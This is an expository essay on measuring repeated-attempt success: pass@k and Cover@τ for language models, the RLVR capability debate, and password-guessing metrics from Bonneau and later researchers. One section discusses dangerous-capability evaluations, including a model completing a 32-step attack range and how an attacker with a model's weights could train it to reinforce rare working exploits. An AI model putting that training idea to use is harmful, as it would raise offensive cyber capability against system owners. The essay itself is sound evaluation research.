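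### Pass@k as a weighted average of Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues also proved that Cover@τ contains everything that pass@k does. Write *G*(τ) for Cover@τ, and *f*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for the pass@k of a single task with success rate *p*. The function *f* is zero at *p* = 0 and has slope *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the slope from 0 to *p* therefore gives back the function:

*f*(*p*) = ∫₀ᵖ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

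The integral can run all the way from 0 to 1 if the integrand includes a factor that equals 1 when τ ≤ *p* and 0 otherwise. Now average over all the tasks. The average of *f*(*p*) is pass@k by definition. On the other side only the added factor differs between tasks, and its average is the share of tasks with *p* ≥ τ, which is *G*(τ). So

pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ *G*(τ) dτ

The weights *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ add up to 1 and form the Beta(1, *k*) distribution, the distribution of the smallest of *k* random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This gives an intuitive reason for the result. If each attempt draws such a number and succeeds when it is at most *p*, then at least one attempt succeeds exactly when the smallest number is at most *p*.

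The three Codex problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 provide a check. Their *G*(τ) is 1 up to τ = 0.005, then 2/3 up to 0.17, then 1/3 up to 0.9, and zero after that. For *k* = 10, the first three ranges have weights of about 0.049, 0.796 and 0.155, and the range above 0.9 has almost none. The weighted average is 0.049 + 0.531 + 0.052 = 0.63, the same pass@10 as before.

At *k* = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As *k* grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0. At *k* = 100, about 95% of it lies below τ = 0.03, and at *k* = 1,024 about 95% lies below τ = 0.003. Pass@1,024 therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model solves at least once in several hundred tries, and hardly at all on how well it does on the tasks it solves often.

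If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is also at least as high at every *k*. Two pass@k curves can therefore cross only if the Cover@τ curves cross too. The crossover that Yue and colleagues found means that the base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems than the trained model does, while the trained model succeeds often on more problems. The remaining dispute is mostly about which of these facts should be called "capability".

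### Telling guesses from solutions

Cover@τ penalizes rare success whatever its cause, so the chemist would score as low as a person guessing among fifty options. It can also score guessing too highly when there are few options. On true-or-false questions, someone who answers by tossing a coin scores 100% at τ = 0.5.

One remedy is to count an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the final answer are correct. Dragoi and colleagues describe a metric that does this, CoT-Pass@k, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its proponents argue that the apparent narrowing after RLVR is an artefact of ordinary pass@k. However, somebody has to grade long pieces of reasoning, and as Sunehag notes, the steps a model writes down don't always reflect what determined its answer.

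A cruder remedy is to keep *k* small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stops at 32 because a very large *k* gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. But a fixed limit doesn't suit every task. With three possible labels, 12 blind guesses include the right one 99% of the time, while 32 attempts at a programming problem would almost never succeed by blind luck.

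A better comparison is with the guess rate *g*, the chance that a blind guess is right. Guessing alone gives a pass@k of 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ, which becomes substantial once *k* approaches 1/*g*. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) identifies this as the point where guessing puts an artificial floor under pass@k. That point is around 30 attempts for the OMEGA problems and around 1,000 for AIME, which is roughly where Yue and colleagues stopped.

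*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a metric called "Reliable Pass@k", which credits a model only if the correct label appears significantly more often than random guessing would produce. For example, suppose a question has three possible labels and the model makes 12 attempts. Random guessing gets four right on average, and eight or more right about 2% of the time. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of rewarding a guess would therefore require eight correct answers, while ordinary pass@12 requires only one.

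The right value of *g* can be higher than one divided by the number of options, because a model that has learned that competition answers are often small numbers will beat uniform random guessing without solving the problem. An evaluator can estimate a more demanding baseline by hiding the question, or by making the model answer without reasoning, much as Yue and colleagues did to filter AIME24.

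### The dispute since 2025

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR creates new capabilities, based on how success rates compound in problems with many steps. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They count a model as incapable of a problem if its success rate is below 2.3%, and as capable if the rate is at least 12.5%. By that standard, the training has created a capability, even though it only improved skills the model already had.

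They tested this on invented systems of algebra that the models couldn't have memorised. RLVR training used only single operations, while the test problems combined two to five. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The experiment supports their account of how the improvement happens, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the two groups use different thresholds for saying that a model can solve a problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would say that the model can't solve this problem, while Yue and colleagues, using 1,024 samples, would most likely say that it can.

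Other evidence casts doubt on the idea of a fixed ceiling. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* attributes the crossovers to training making some problems easier for the model and others harder. Le and colleagues added several rewordings of each problem to the training, which raised one small model's pass@32 on AIME24 from 45% before training to 57%, compared with 46% after standard GRPO. A *k* of 32 is too small to show what would happen at 1,024. On the other hand, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every comparison it ran, while accuracy rose, as one would expect if training concentrates a model on fewer approaches.

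By 2026 it had become common to report both pass@1 and pass@k at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures the change in pass@256 after training, but describes it as useful only alongside pass@1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, still equates pass@1 with reliability and pass@k with "capability, or coverage", and warns against switching between them without saying so to make a result look better.

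### Rare success on dangerous tasks

The objection that a rare success may be a lucky guess is much weaker when the task is to break into a computer. If the flag hidden in a target contains 16 random hexadecimal digits, a million blind guesses have less than a one in ten trillion chance of including it. Random inputs do sometimes crash programs, and security researchers use them to look for flaws, but turning a crash into a working exploit usually takes many further steps that have to fit together. Kimi K3 completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones in one run out of ten, which left its success rate uncertain but can't plausibly be explained by a lucky guess.

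Some tests of dangerous knowledge are much more vulnerable to lucky guessing. On a virology question with four options, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Pass@k is almost meaningless there, and evaluators would do better to compare single-attempt accuracy with the 25% expected from chance. A written laboratory protocol falls in between. Random typing wouldn't produce a correct one, but a model that knows the usual procedures might guess the right temperature or reagent from a short list of plausible ones. The relevant baseline is the success rate of someone who picks at random from the same list.

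Long tasks also make rare success more informative about skill. A task with 32 independent steps is completed only 3% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and 19% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. Real attacks don't divide neatly into independent steps, and an agent can often repeat a failed step. Still, a model that rarely finishes may be good at nearly everything the attack requires, and a modest improvement could make it finish often.

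The chemist is therefore the better comparison for harm, and the budget account fits her case. If one batch is enough for an attack and she can tell which batch worked, the 49 failures mostly just add expense. The conditional analysis can also accommodate her case, because it doesn't fix how reliable a system must be, and its defenders accept that any success may be cause for concern for some harmful acts. But if they lower the required reliability far enough, the two accounts differ only in whether success must depend on the task, and a working exploit for a particular target nearly always meets that condition.

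Yue and colleagues' results give another reason to take rare successes seriously, even if nobody could afford many attempts. Their training run raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5% by rewarding successes that the model already produced some of the time. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* uses pass@k on the training problems to predict whether a model knows enough to benefit from such training. An attacker who has a model's weights and an automatic way to check for success could train the model on exploits in the same way. The training could reinforce even a success rate of one in a hundred, but it would have nothing to reward if the model never succeeded on the task or on easier versions of it.

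## How password researchers measure guessing

Password researchers have studied success through repeated guesses since the 1970s. A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can check a guess by hashing it and seeing whether the result matches. The hash is therefore a nearly perfect verifier, and the share of accounts the thief breaks into depends heavily on the number of guesses.

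For decades, researchers tested passwords by attacking a collection of them and reporting the crack rate, the share they broke. In 1979, Morris and Thompson recovered 84% of 3,000 passwords. Researchers broke 22% to 24% in two studies from around 1990, 8% in another in 1999, and 11% in a 2006 study of passwords built from memorable phrases. Each team used its own word list and decided when to stop, so the lower rates in later studies might reflect worse or shorter attacks rather than better passwords.

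### Four faults in crack rates

In 2012, Joseph Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, identified four faults in this research: comparability, repeatability, evaluator dependency and unsoundness.

Crack rates are hard to compare unless researchers also report the number of guesses. Researchers reported crack rates for word lists of very different sizes, and some gave only the running time of their software, which depends on the computer.

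The studies were also hard to repeat. Most of those from the previous decade used the cracking program John the Ripper, which had gone through 21 versions since 2001 and offered 20 word lists and many settings. Other researchers used private software that nobody else could run.

Evaluator dependency means that the result depends on the attacker's choices as well as the passwords. One team attacked a set of MySpace passwords that the security expert Bruce Schneier had analysed three years earlier. It achieved comparable success with about a hundredth of the guesses because it used a better word list.

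The method criticized as unsound estimates a password's strength without trying to crack it. Many researchers based these estimates on the password's length and the kinds of characters in it, following a rule of thumb in a US government guideline. The estimates depend on assumptions about how people choose passwords, and they had predicted actual cracking poorly.

To avoid this problem, Bonneau left cracking software out of the measurement. He imagined an ideal attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is, but not who uses it, and who guesses the most popular passwords first. This attacker's success depends only on the passwords' popularity, so two researchers with the same data must get the same result.

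### Guess numbers and guessing curves

A password's guess number is how many guesses a given attack makes before it reaches that password. If the attack stops first, the researcher knows only that the number is larger than the cutoff. A guessing curve plots the share of passwords found against the number of guesses per account.

Suppose a site's users choose among only four passwords, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ideal attacker tries them in that order on every account.

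| Guesses per account | Share of accounts broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 100% |

Bonneau uses three measures to describe such a curve. Here *p*₁ is the probability of the most popular password, *p*₂ is that of the next most popular, and so on.

The β-success-rate is the share of accounts that an attacker breaks with β guesses each:

λ_β = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_β

In the example, λ₂ = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

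The same curve also gives the α-work-factor, μ_α, which is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks at least a share α of the accounts. One guess per account breaks 40% of the accounts and two break 70%, so μ₀.₆ = 2.

However, an attacker with a limit of two guesses won't always use both, because he stops working on an account once he is in. The α-guesswork, *G*_α, which Bonneau introduced, is the average number of guesses he actually makes per account. With μ short for μ_α and λ for the share of accounts that μ guesses break,

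*G*_α = (1 − λ)μ + (1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + μ × *p*_μ)

The first term covers the accounts the attacker fails to open, each of which takes the full μ guesses. The bracket covers the accounts the attacker opens within μ guesses. In the example, 40% of accounts open on the first guess, 30% open on the second, and the other 30% stay closed after two guesses, so *G*₀.₆ = 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6.

These measures have different units, which makes them awkward to compare. Bonneau converts each into an effective key length by asking how many equally popular passwords would be just as hard to guess, and taking the base-2 logarithm of that number. The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Among *N* equally popular passwords, β guesses succeed with probability β/*N*. Setting this equal to λ_β gives *N* = β/λ_β, so the effective key length is

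log₂(β / λ_β)

For two guesses in the example, that is log₂(2/0.7), or 1.51 bits. Four equally popular passwords would give 2 bits. The formula for the work factor is log₂(μ/λ), which also gives 1.51 bits here.

The conversion for α-guesswork needs a correction. Even when all passwords are equally popular, the average number of guesses per broken account falls as the attacker goes on, from *N* if he makes one guess per account to (*N* + 1)/2 if he exhausts the list. Bonneau's formula removes this effect:

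log₂(2*G*_α/λ − 1) − log₂(2 − λ)

In the example it gives 1.46 bits. If all *N* passwords are equally popular, all three formulas give log₂ *N* no matter when the attacker stops. Any slope in the guessing curve, once converted to bits, therefore comes from some passwords being more popular than others.

### Why the usual averages mislead

Before this, researchers often summarised a collection of passwords by its Shannon entropy, the average of −log₂ *p* over users. Entropy roughly measures how many yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a password when each question can be about any set of passwords, such as "does it start with a letter from A to M?" But an attacker guessing against a login page or hash can only check one particular password at a time.

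Suppose half of all users choose "123456" and every other user has a random 128-bit string. The entropy is 65 bits, which sounds safe, but the attacker's first guess opens half the accounts. In Bonneau's terms, the effective key length for α = 0.5 is 1 bit. He cites proofs that the gap between entropy and effective key length can be arbitrarily large for any success rate below 100%.

Mean guesswork is the average number of guesses needed to find each password, assuming the attacker never gives up. Under that assumption, a few very strong passwords can determine the average. In 2009, hackers leaked 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou. More than twenty of the users, or over 1 in 2²¹, seemed to have random 128-bit strings as passwords, and finding such a string takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. Even if every other password took no guesses, the mean would be at least 2¹²⁷/2²¹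 = 2¹⁰⁶, or about 8 × 10³¹. Any real attacker would skip those twenty or so accounts. α-guesswork allows for this by assuming that he stops once he has broken the share of accounts he wants.

### Online and offline attackers

Where an attacker stops on the curve depends mainly on how he checks his guesses. *Guessing human-chosen secrets* (2012), Bonneau's dissertation, distinguishes online from offline guessing. An online attacker submits guesses to the real login page, where the site can slow him down, lock the account or make him solve a puzzle. An offline attacker has stolen the hashes or something else derived from the passwords, and checks guesses on his own machines, limited only by his computing resources.

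For an online attack, the site's limit on guesses largely determines β, and the useful measure is the share of accounts an attacker can break into within that limit. Usability researchers recommended a limit of 10 guesses, US government guidelines recommended 3, and many sites set none. Bonneau used 10 as his benchmark.

An offline attacker has no such fixed limit. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) made roughly 10 billion guesses a second against a fast hash function on a machine with six graphics processors. At that speed, 10¹⁴ guesses take under three hours. Sites can choose a deliberately slow hash function, which makes every guess take longer by the same factor but doesn't change the curve. For offline attacks it makes more sense to fix a share of accounts, such as half, and measure how much work it takes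 to break them. How many guesses a particular attacker would make depends on what they cost him and what an account is worth.

The dissertation also distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at one person, from trawling attacks, which aim at as many accounts as possible. A trawler limited to 10 guesses per account can still make 10 million guesses if he has a list of a million accounts. He will mostly break into accounts with popular passwords and miss those of careful users. Bonneau's ideal attacker is a trawler, so Bonneau's curves are of little use for predicting the success of someone who knows the victim's birthday or has found her password for another site.

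### Seventy million Yahoo passwords

To draw a guessing curve, Bonneau needed to know how popular real passwords were, without seeing them. Yahoo let him place a program in front of some of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. The program combined each password with a secret random key, hashed the result and counted how often each hash occurred. Identical passwords had identical hashes, so they could still be counted together. The researchers destroyed the key before they analysed the data so that nobody could test guesses against the hashes. The program recorded 69,301,337 users.

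The most popular password alone accounted for 1.08% of them. Against 10 guesses per account, the passwords provided 9.1 bits of security. Against an attacker who wanted half of all accounts, they provided 21.6 bits by α-guesswork. Bonneau rounds these to under 10 bits online and about 20 bits offline. Turning his published bit values for the success rate and work factor back into guesses gives a rough version of the curve:

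| Guesses per account | Estimated share of accounts broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 55,000 | 25% |
| 2.1 million | 50% |
| 106 million | 75% |

The attacker's returns diminish steeply. Breaking half the accounts takes nearly 40 times as many guesses as breaking a quarter, and breaking three quarters takes 50 times as many as breaking half. Still, an offline attacker facing a fast hash can quickly make 106 million guesses, and Bonneau concluded that no practical slowing of the hash could prevent such an attacker from breaking many accounts.

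Groups of users differed less than one might expect, but which group had the stronger passwords could depend on the attacker. German-speaking users had stronger passwords than English-speaking users against 10 guesses (9.7 bits to 9.0), but weaker ones against an attacker who wanted half the accounts (19.7 bits to 21.5). Their guessing curves must therefore cross, so neither group has stronger passwords in general. Users who had stored a payment card by shopping with Yahoo avoided the weakest passwords and scored 10.5 bits against 10 guesses, but they were no better than average against an offline attack.

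### Passwords seen only once

Even this sample was too small to show the whole curve. Of the 69 million users, 42.5% had a password that nobody else in the sample used. One more user would have been much like a random user already in the sample, and so would also have had roughly a 42.5% chance of having a password that Bonneau had never seen.

Measures that depend on rare passwords are very unreliable. The total number of different passwords, the entropy and the mean guesswork all kept rising as the sample grew, with no sign of levelling off. By contrast, the estimated frequency of a password that occurs *f* times has a typical relative error of about 1/√*f*, or 1% for a password that 10,000 people share. The start of the curve, which matters for online attacks, is therefore easy to measure even with modest samples.

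Bonneau found that his direct estimates were good as long as they used only passwords that occurred at least six times. For the rest, he fitted a mathematical model that linguists use for rare words. With it, samples of 500,000 users gave work factors within 1 bit of those from the full data. This suggests that the model's estimates are consistent, but it doesn't show that the model is right, and a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the passwords followed it exactly. The 75% row of the table depends on this model, because a list of every password in the sample would open only about 57.5% of new users' accounts.

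### Estimating guess numbers without guessing

Bonneau's curves show how well an ideal attacker would do against a whole population of passwords. They can't show how many guesses one rare password would take or how a particular attack performs. To learn those things, researchers had to run the attack, and one team used a cluster of 64 machines for several days to simulate about 2⁴⁵ guesses.

*Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Dell'Amico and Filippone, 2015) introduced a way to avoid nearly all of this work. Modern attacks use a probabilistic model, trained on leaked passwords, that assigns a probability to every possible password. The attacker guesses the most probable passwords first, so a password's position in the order depends on how many others have a higher probability. Counting those one by one is infeasible if there are 2⁸⁰ of them, but it takes little compute to generate random passwords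 from the model, each with the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the researcher generates *n* passwords in this way and wants to estimate how many passwords come before a password *a*. For each generated password *b* that is more probable than *a*, she adds 1/(*n* × *p*(*b*)) to a total, where *p*(*b*) is the probability of *b*. Since *b* turns up *n* × *p*(*b*) times on average, each password ahead of *a* adds an average of 1 to the total, however rare it is.

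In the four-password example, the least popular password, with probability 0.1, has three ahead of it. If ten random draws produce the four passwords 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, the estimate is 4/4 + 3/3 + 2/2 = 3, which is correct. If they produce them 5, 3, 1 and 1 times, the estimate is 5/4 + 3/3 + 1/2 = 2.75. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Dell’Amico and Filippone got the error down to about 1% with 100,000 generated passwords, and could estimate attacks of up to 2⁸⁰ guesses. Stanek (2024), in *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, later made the estimates slightly more precise and, by using some extra memory, faster to compute.

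The method's estimates get much worse for very strong passwords, because the sample contains few passwords that are about as improbable, and each one that does appear adds a huge amount to the total. The guess number also depends on the chosen model. A password with probability 2⁻¹⁵ might be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another, so probabilities can't replace guess numbers when comparing models.

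When Dell'Amico and Filippone compared several attacks on the RockYou passwords, the best attack depended on the number of guesses. Attacks that learn common templates, such as a word followed by digits, did best early on but missed about a third of the passwords no matter how many guesses they made. Attacks that predict each character from the previous two or three overtook them later, so a ranking at a single guess budget would not have shown the change in order.

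### When one attack misjudges a password

Ur and colleagues tested how far researchers could trust a single attack. They ran four automated attacks on passwords that people created under various rules, and hired KoreLogic, a firm of professional password crackers, to attack the harder sets.

The guess number for an individual password can vary greatly between attacks. John the Ripper found "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st guess, while an attack based on templates had not found it after about a trillion guesses. The template attack splits a password wherever the type of character changes, so it broke this one into "P", "@", "ssw", "0", "rd" and "!" and did not match it to the word "password". But it found "12345678password" after 130,555 guesses, and John the Ripper never did. For 51% of the passwords that at least one of these two attacks found, the two guess numbers differed by more than a factor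 of ten.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of attack. On passwords that had to include all four types of character, the popular program Hashcat broke about 2% with its default rules and 30% with rules from an experienced user. Many published studies had used default settings, so they probably made passwords look safer than they were.

Ur and colleagues recommend taking the lowest guess number from several well-configured attacks. By this measure, guessing 30% of the same passwords took just under 10¹¹ guesses, compared with almost 10¹² for John the Ripper alone and over 10¹³ for Hashcat alone. The measure slightly overstates the attacker's ability, because he doesn't know in advance which attack will succeed. Running all four attacks in turn may take him up to four times as many guesses, but that is small compared with tenfold or hundredfold differences.

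Up to about 10¹³ guesses, this minimum matched or beat the professionals. At that point, a KoreLogic analyst studied the passwords already broken and wrote new rules, and the firm's success rate jumped. None of the automated attacks learned from its successes in this way. In *A Survey on Password Guessing*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) still considered automated models far from real attackers.

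Combining attacks helps because they make different guesses. *Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (Parish, Cushing and colleagues, 2020) compared six attacks and found that they often produced dissimilar guesses even after training on the same passwords. Combinations of attacks that need little compute did as well as computationally intensive attacks.

The choice of attack matters less for large groups of passwords. Ur and colleagues found that all four attacks led to similar conclusions about which password rules were safer, because many of the errors on individual passwords averaged out. Bonneau's data also suggest that using the wrong word list matters less when the attacker tries only popular passwords. He simulated attacks of 1,000 guesses using lists from speakers of another language. In the worst case, the best list for Vietnamese speakers broke 2.1% of French speakers' accounts,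 compared with 10.0% for the best French list. The best local list never broke more than 2.2 times as many accounts as a single worldwide list.

### Bounds on the ideal attacker

Even the best combination of known attacks may fall far short of the best possible attack. In *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, Blocki and Liu (2021) returned to Bonneau's ideal attacker and asked what can be proved about that attacker's guessing curve from a sample of passwords, without assuming the curve has a particular shape.

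The obvious estimate of an attacker's success treats the sample as the whole population. It ranks the sampled passwords by frequency and adds up the shares of the most common ones, counting one password per guess. This overstates the attacker's success, because the list contains every password in the sample, so guessing the whole list always breaks 100% of it. Blocki and Liu give an extreme example in which 2³³ people, more than the world's population, have random 56-bit passwords. By this estimate, 2³³ guesses would break every account, but the true share is about one in eight million.

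The same estimate is useful as an upper bound, because the *G* most common passwords in the sample cover at least as much of the sample as the *G* passwords that are truly most popular. The true success rate is therefore unlikely to exceed the estimate by more than a small allowance for chance.

To get a lower bound, Blocki and Liu split the sample in two. They listed the most common passwords in one part and tried them on the other, which contained 25,000 passwords. The ideal attacker has at least as much information as this list contains, so must do at least as well on average. Testing on separate passwords also removes the circularity, because no guess succeeds merely because it was copied from the accounts under attack.

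The two bounds are very close when the number of guesses is small compared with the sample, so Bonneau's direct estimates are reliable there. At larger numbers of guesses the bounds separate, and the simple lower bound stops rising once the list runs out of passwords. To tighten the bounds, Blocki and Liu searched all the popularity distributions that could plausibly have produced the observed numbers of passwords seen once, twice and so on, and took the lowest and highest success rates among them. For RockYou at 130 million guesses, this raised the lower bound from 62.6% to 72.7%.

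Blocki and Liu then compared the bounds with the best available cracking tools. On passwords from the web-hosting company 000webhost, none of these tools broke more than 14% with 8.4 million guesses per account. The ideal attacker would break at least 39.16%, with 99% confidence. Taking the minimum guess number over several tools, as Ur and colleagues advise, can therefore still underestimate an attacker considerably. But part of the gap may arise because the ideal attacker knows exactly how popular each password is on this site, which few attackers know. Blocki and Liu use the ideal attacker anyway because tools improve, and a security policy based on today's tools would need revising each time they do.

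All these bounds assume that the passwords are independent draws from one population. A collection of LinkedIn passwords did not meet this assumption. Blocki and Liu searched for a distribution that could plausibly have produced the collection and found none. It contained 177.5 million passwords but only 164.6 million different email addresses, so some users had probably been counted twice.

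## Applying guessing curves to AI models

Giving a model 100 attempts at every task in a benchmark is much like making 100 password guesses at every account on a website. If we treat tasks as accounts and attempts as guesses, a plot of pass@k against *k* is the model's guessing curve, and the password measures have counterparts for models.

| Password security | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Account | Task |
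| Guess | Attempt |
| Cracking program, word list and rules | Model, scaffold and instructions |
| λ_β, the share of accounts broken with β guesses each | pass@k |
| μ_α, the fewest guesses per account that break a share α | The smallest *k* at which pass@k reaches a target |
| *G*_α, the average guesses per account if the attacker stops once he is in | The average attempts per task if the searcher stops after a success |

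An evaluator can calculate the last of these from the curve. Attempt number *j* + 1 takes place only if the first *j* attempts failed, which happens on a share 1 − pass@j of the tasks. With a budget of *k*, the average number of attempts per task is therefore

1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@(*k* − 1))

The same sum works for passwords. In the four-password example, the first guess breaks 40% of accounts, so the other 60% receive a second guess. With a limit of two guesses, the average is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 guesses per account, which matches the result of Bonneau's formula.

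This correspondence is an analogy, not an established evaluation method, but researchers have applied guess numbers to language models before. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) planted random numbers in a model's training text and measured how well the model had memorised them. They imagined an attacker who ranks every possible number by the probability the model assigns it, then guesses in that order. A secret's "exposure" is log₂ of the number of possibilities minus log₂ of the secret's rank. For a nine-digit number, ranking first gives about 30 bits and ranking thousandth gives about 20. A secret the model hasn't memorised would typically rank near the middle, which gives about 1 bit.

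Exposure is practical to compute because the researcher knows the secret and can check the probability the model assigns to it. But a working exploit can take many forms. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of one 200-token solution, it will write that exact text less than once in a billion attempts on average, yet it may often solve the task in other ways. The success rate is the total probability of all the texts that work, so evaluators usually have to estimate it by running attempts.

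### Guessing with and without repeats

The main difference from password guessing is that a password attacker works down a list and never tries the same password twice. A model that starts each attempt afresh has no record of earlier failures, so it samples with replacement and can repeat the same failure many times.

To see what this costs, suppose a task has *N* candidate answers, of which exactly one is correct. Candidate *i* is correct with probability *p*ᵢ, and the model produces it with probability *q*ᵢ on each attempt. Something that happens with probability *q* on each try takes 1/*q* tries on average, so if candidate *i* is correct, the model needs 1/*q*ᵢ attempts on average. Weighting each candidate by its chance of being correct gives

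expected attempts = *p*₁/*q*₁ + *p*₂/*q*₂ + … + *p*_N/*q*_N

If the model produces each candidate with the same probability that it is correct, so that *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, every term equals 1 and the sum is *N*. Picking candidates uniformly at random, with *q*ᵢ = 1/*N*, also gives *N*. On average, a searcher who samples in proportion to well-informed probabilities does no better than one who ignores them. Press made this point about airport security in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Officers who screen travellers in proportion to suspicion waste most of their effort rescreening the same innocent people.

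The best *q* lies between these two. Moving a little probability onto candidate *i* reduces its term at the rate *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ². If this rate is higher for one candidate than for another, shifting probability from the second to the first lowers the total. The rates are therefore all equal at the minimum, which makes *q*ᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ. The sum is then (√*p*₁ + … + √*p*_N)².

Suppose there are three ways into a certain kind of network. The first is the right one in 90% of networks, the second in 9% and the third in 1%, and the right one always works when tried. Trying them in that order takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.11 attempts on average. Sampling from *p*, which means picking each way at random with those same probabilities on every attempt, takes 3 on average, partly because the third way takes 100 attempts on average in the few networks where it is the right one. The best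 fixed probabilities for random sampling are about 70%, 22% and 7%, which bring the average down to 1.82 attempts.

The best strategy for a small budget is different:

| Attempts | In order | Always the first way | Sampling from *p* | Sampling from √*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 82% | 65% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 95.6% | 98.8% |

*Why Botnets Work* (Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern for the 10,000 most common passwords in a sample leaked from Adobe. Square-root sampling reduced the expected number of guesses from 10,000 to roughly 6,600, but sampling from the true frequencies did better when the attacker could make only a few guesses.

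This helps explain why Codex did best at a low temperature with one sample and at a higher temperature with 100. Temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 2 applied to whole answers would turn *p* into √*p*. Models apply temperature one token at a time, which Salamatian and colleagues note is equivalent when the characters are independent. In ordinary text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the match is only rough. Raising the temperature also adds mistakes to long answers, which the three-way example leaves out.

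The table may also help explain the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. Training to predict text pushes a model towards producing each continuation about as often as it occurs, which resembles sampling from *p*. RLVR concentrates the model on whatever worked most often, which moves it towards always trying the first way. That raises the success rate for one attempt and lowers it for ten, even though the model has learned nothing new about the other two ways and has forgotten nothing.

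The average numbers of attempts differ much more when there are more candidates. Press considers probabilities that fall as a power of rank. If the *i*th most likely of a million candidates has a probability proportional to 1/*i*², finding the correct one takes on average about 9 attempts in order of probability, 126 with square-root sampling and a million when sampling from *p*. Nearly all of the million-attempt average comes from candidates that are almost never correct. As with mean guesswork for passwords, a searcher who is willing to give up avoids most of these attempts.

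Guessing in order of probability requires a ranked list, though, and long answers have too many possible forms to list. *Exact Probability Distribution versus Entropy* (Andersson, 2014) calculates the average number of guesses needed to find a word when the guesser tries the most probable words first. An exact calculation requires sorting the probabilities of every possible word, which is feasible only for short words and small alphabets. Even a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, so a model has to sample answers instead.

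Agents working in parallel face the same problem for another reason. Salamatian and colleagues studied botnets, networks of hijacked computers that attack a password together without knowing what the others have tried. Dividing the list of guesses among the computers in advance can delay success if the computer assigned the right password is slow. The researchers proved that random guessing can match a coordinated attack in one respect if the computers sample from √*p*. For long passwords made of independent characters, each extra character eventually multiplies the expected number of guesses by the same factor in both cases.

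Sampling from *p* has a larger factor than square-root sampling. For strings of two symbols that occur 80% and 20% of the time, the factor is 2 for sampling from *p* and 1.8 for square-root sampling. Finding a string of 40 symbols therefore takes about 1.1 trillion guesses on average when sampling from *p*, and about 16 billion with square-root sampling. Merhav and Cohen (2018) showed in *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute–Force Attacks* that guessers can achieve the lower growth rate without knowing the symbols' frequencies. Repeated guesses are therefore a much smaller handicap for a searcher whose guesses are varied enough.

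### The equivalent single-attempt rate

Bonneau's conversion into bits doesn't suit AI models, because they repeat themselves. It assumes that β guesses among *N* equally popular passwords succeed with probability β/*N*, which is true only if the attacker never repeats a guess. A task with a single-attempt success rate of 2% has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. His formula would convert the first figure into 50 equally popular passwords and the second into 115, although the task is the same.

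For sampling, the natural question is what single-attempt success rate would produce the observed pass@k if every task had the same one. Setting 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ equal to pass@k and solving for *r* gives the equivalent single-attempt rate:

*r*ₖ = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/*k*)

If all tasks are equally hard, the equivalent rate *r*ₖ is the same for every *k*. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 60%. Its equivalent rate falls from 2% at *k* = 1 to 1 − 0.4^(1/100) = 0.91% at *k* = 100. If the tasks were equally hard, its pass@100 would be 87%, so some tasks must be much harder for this model than others.

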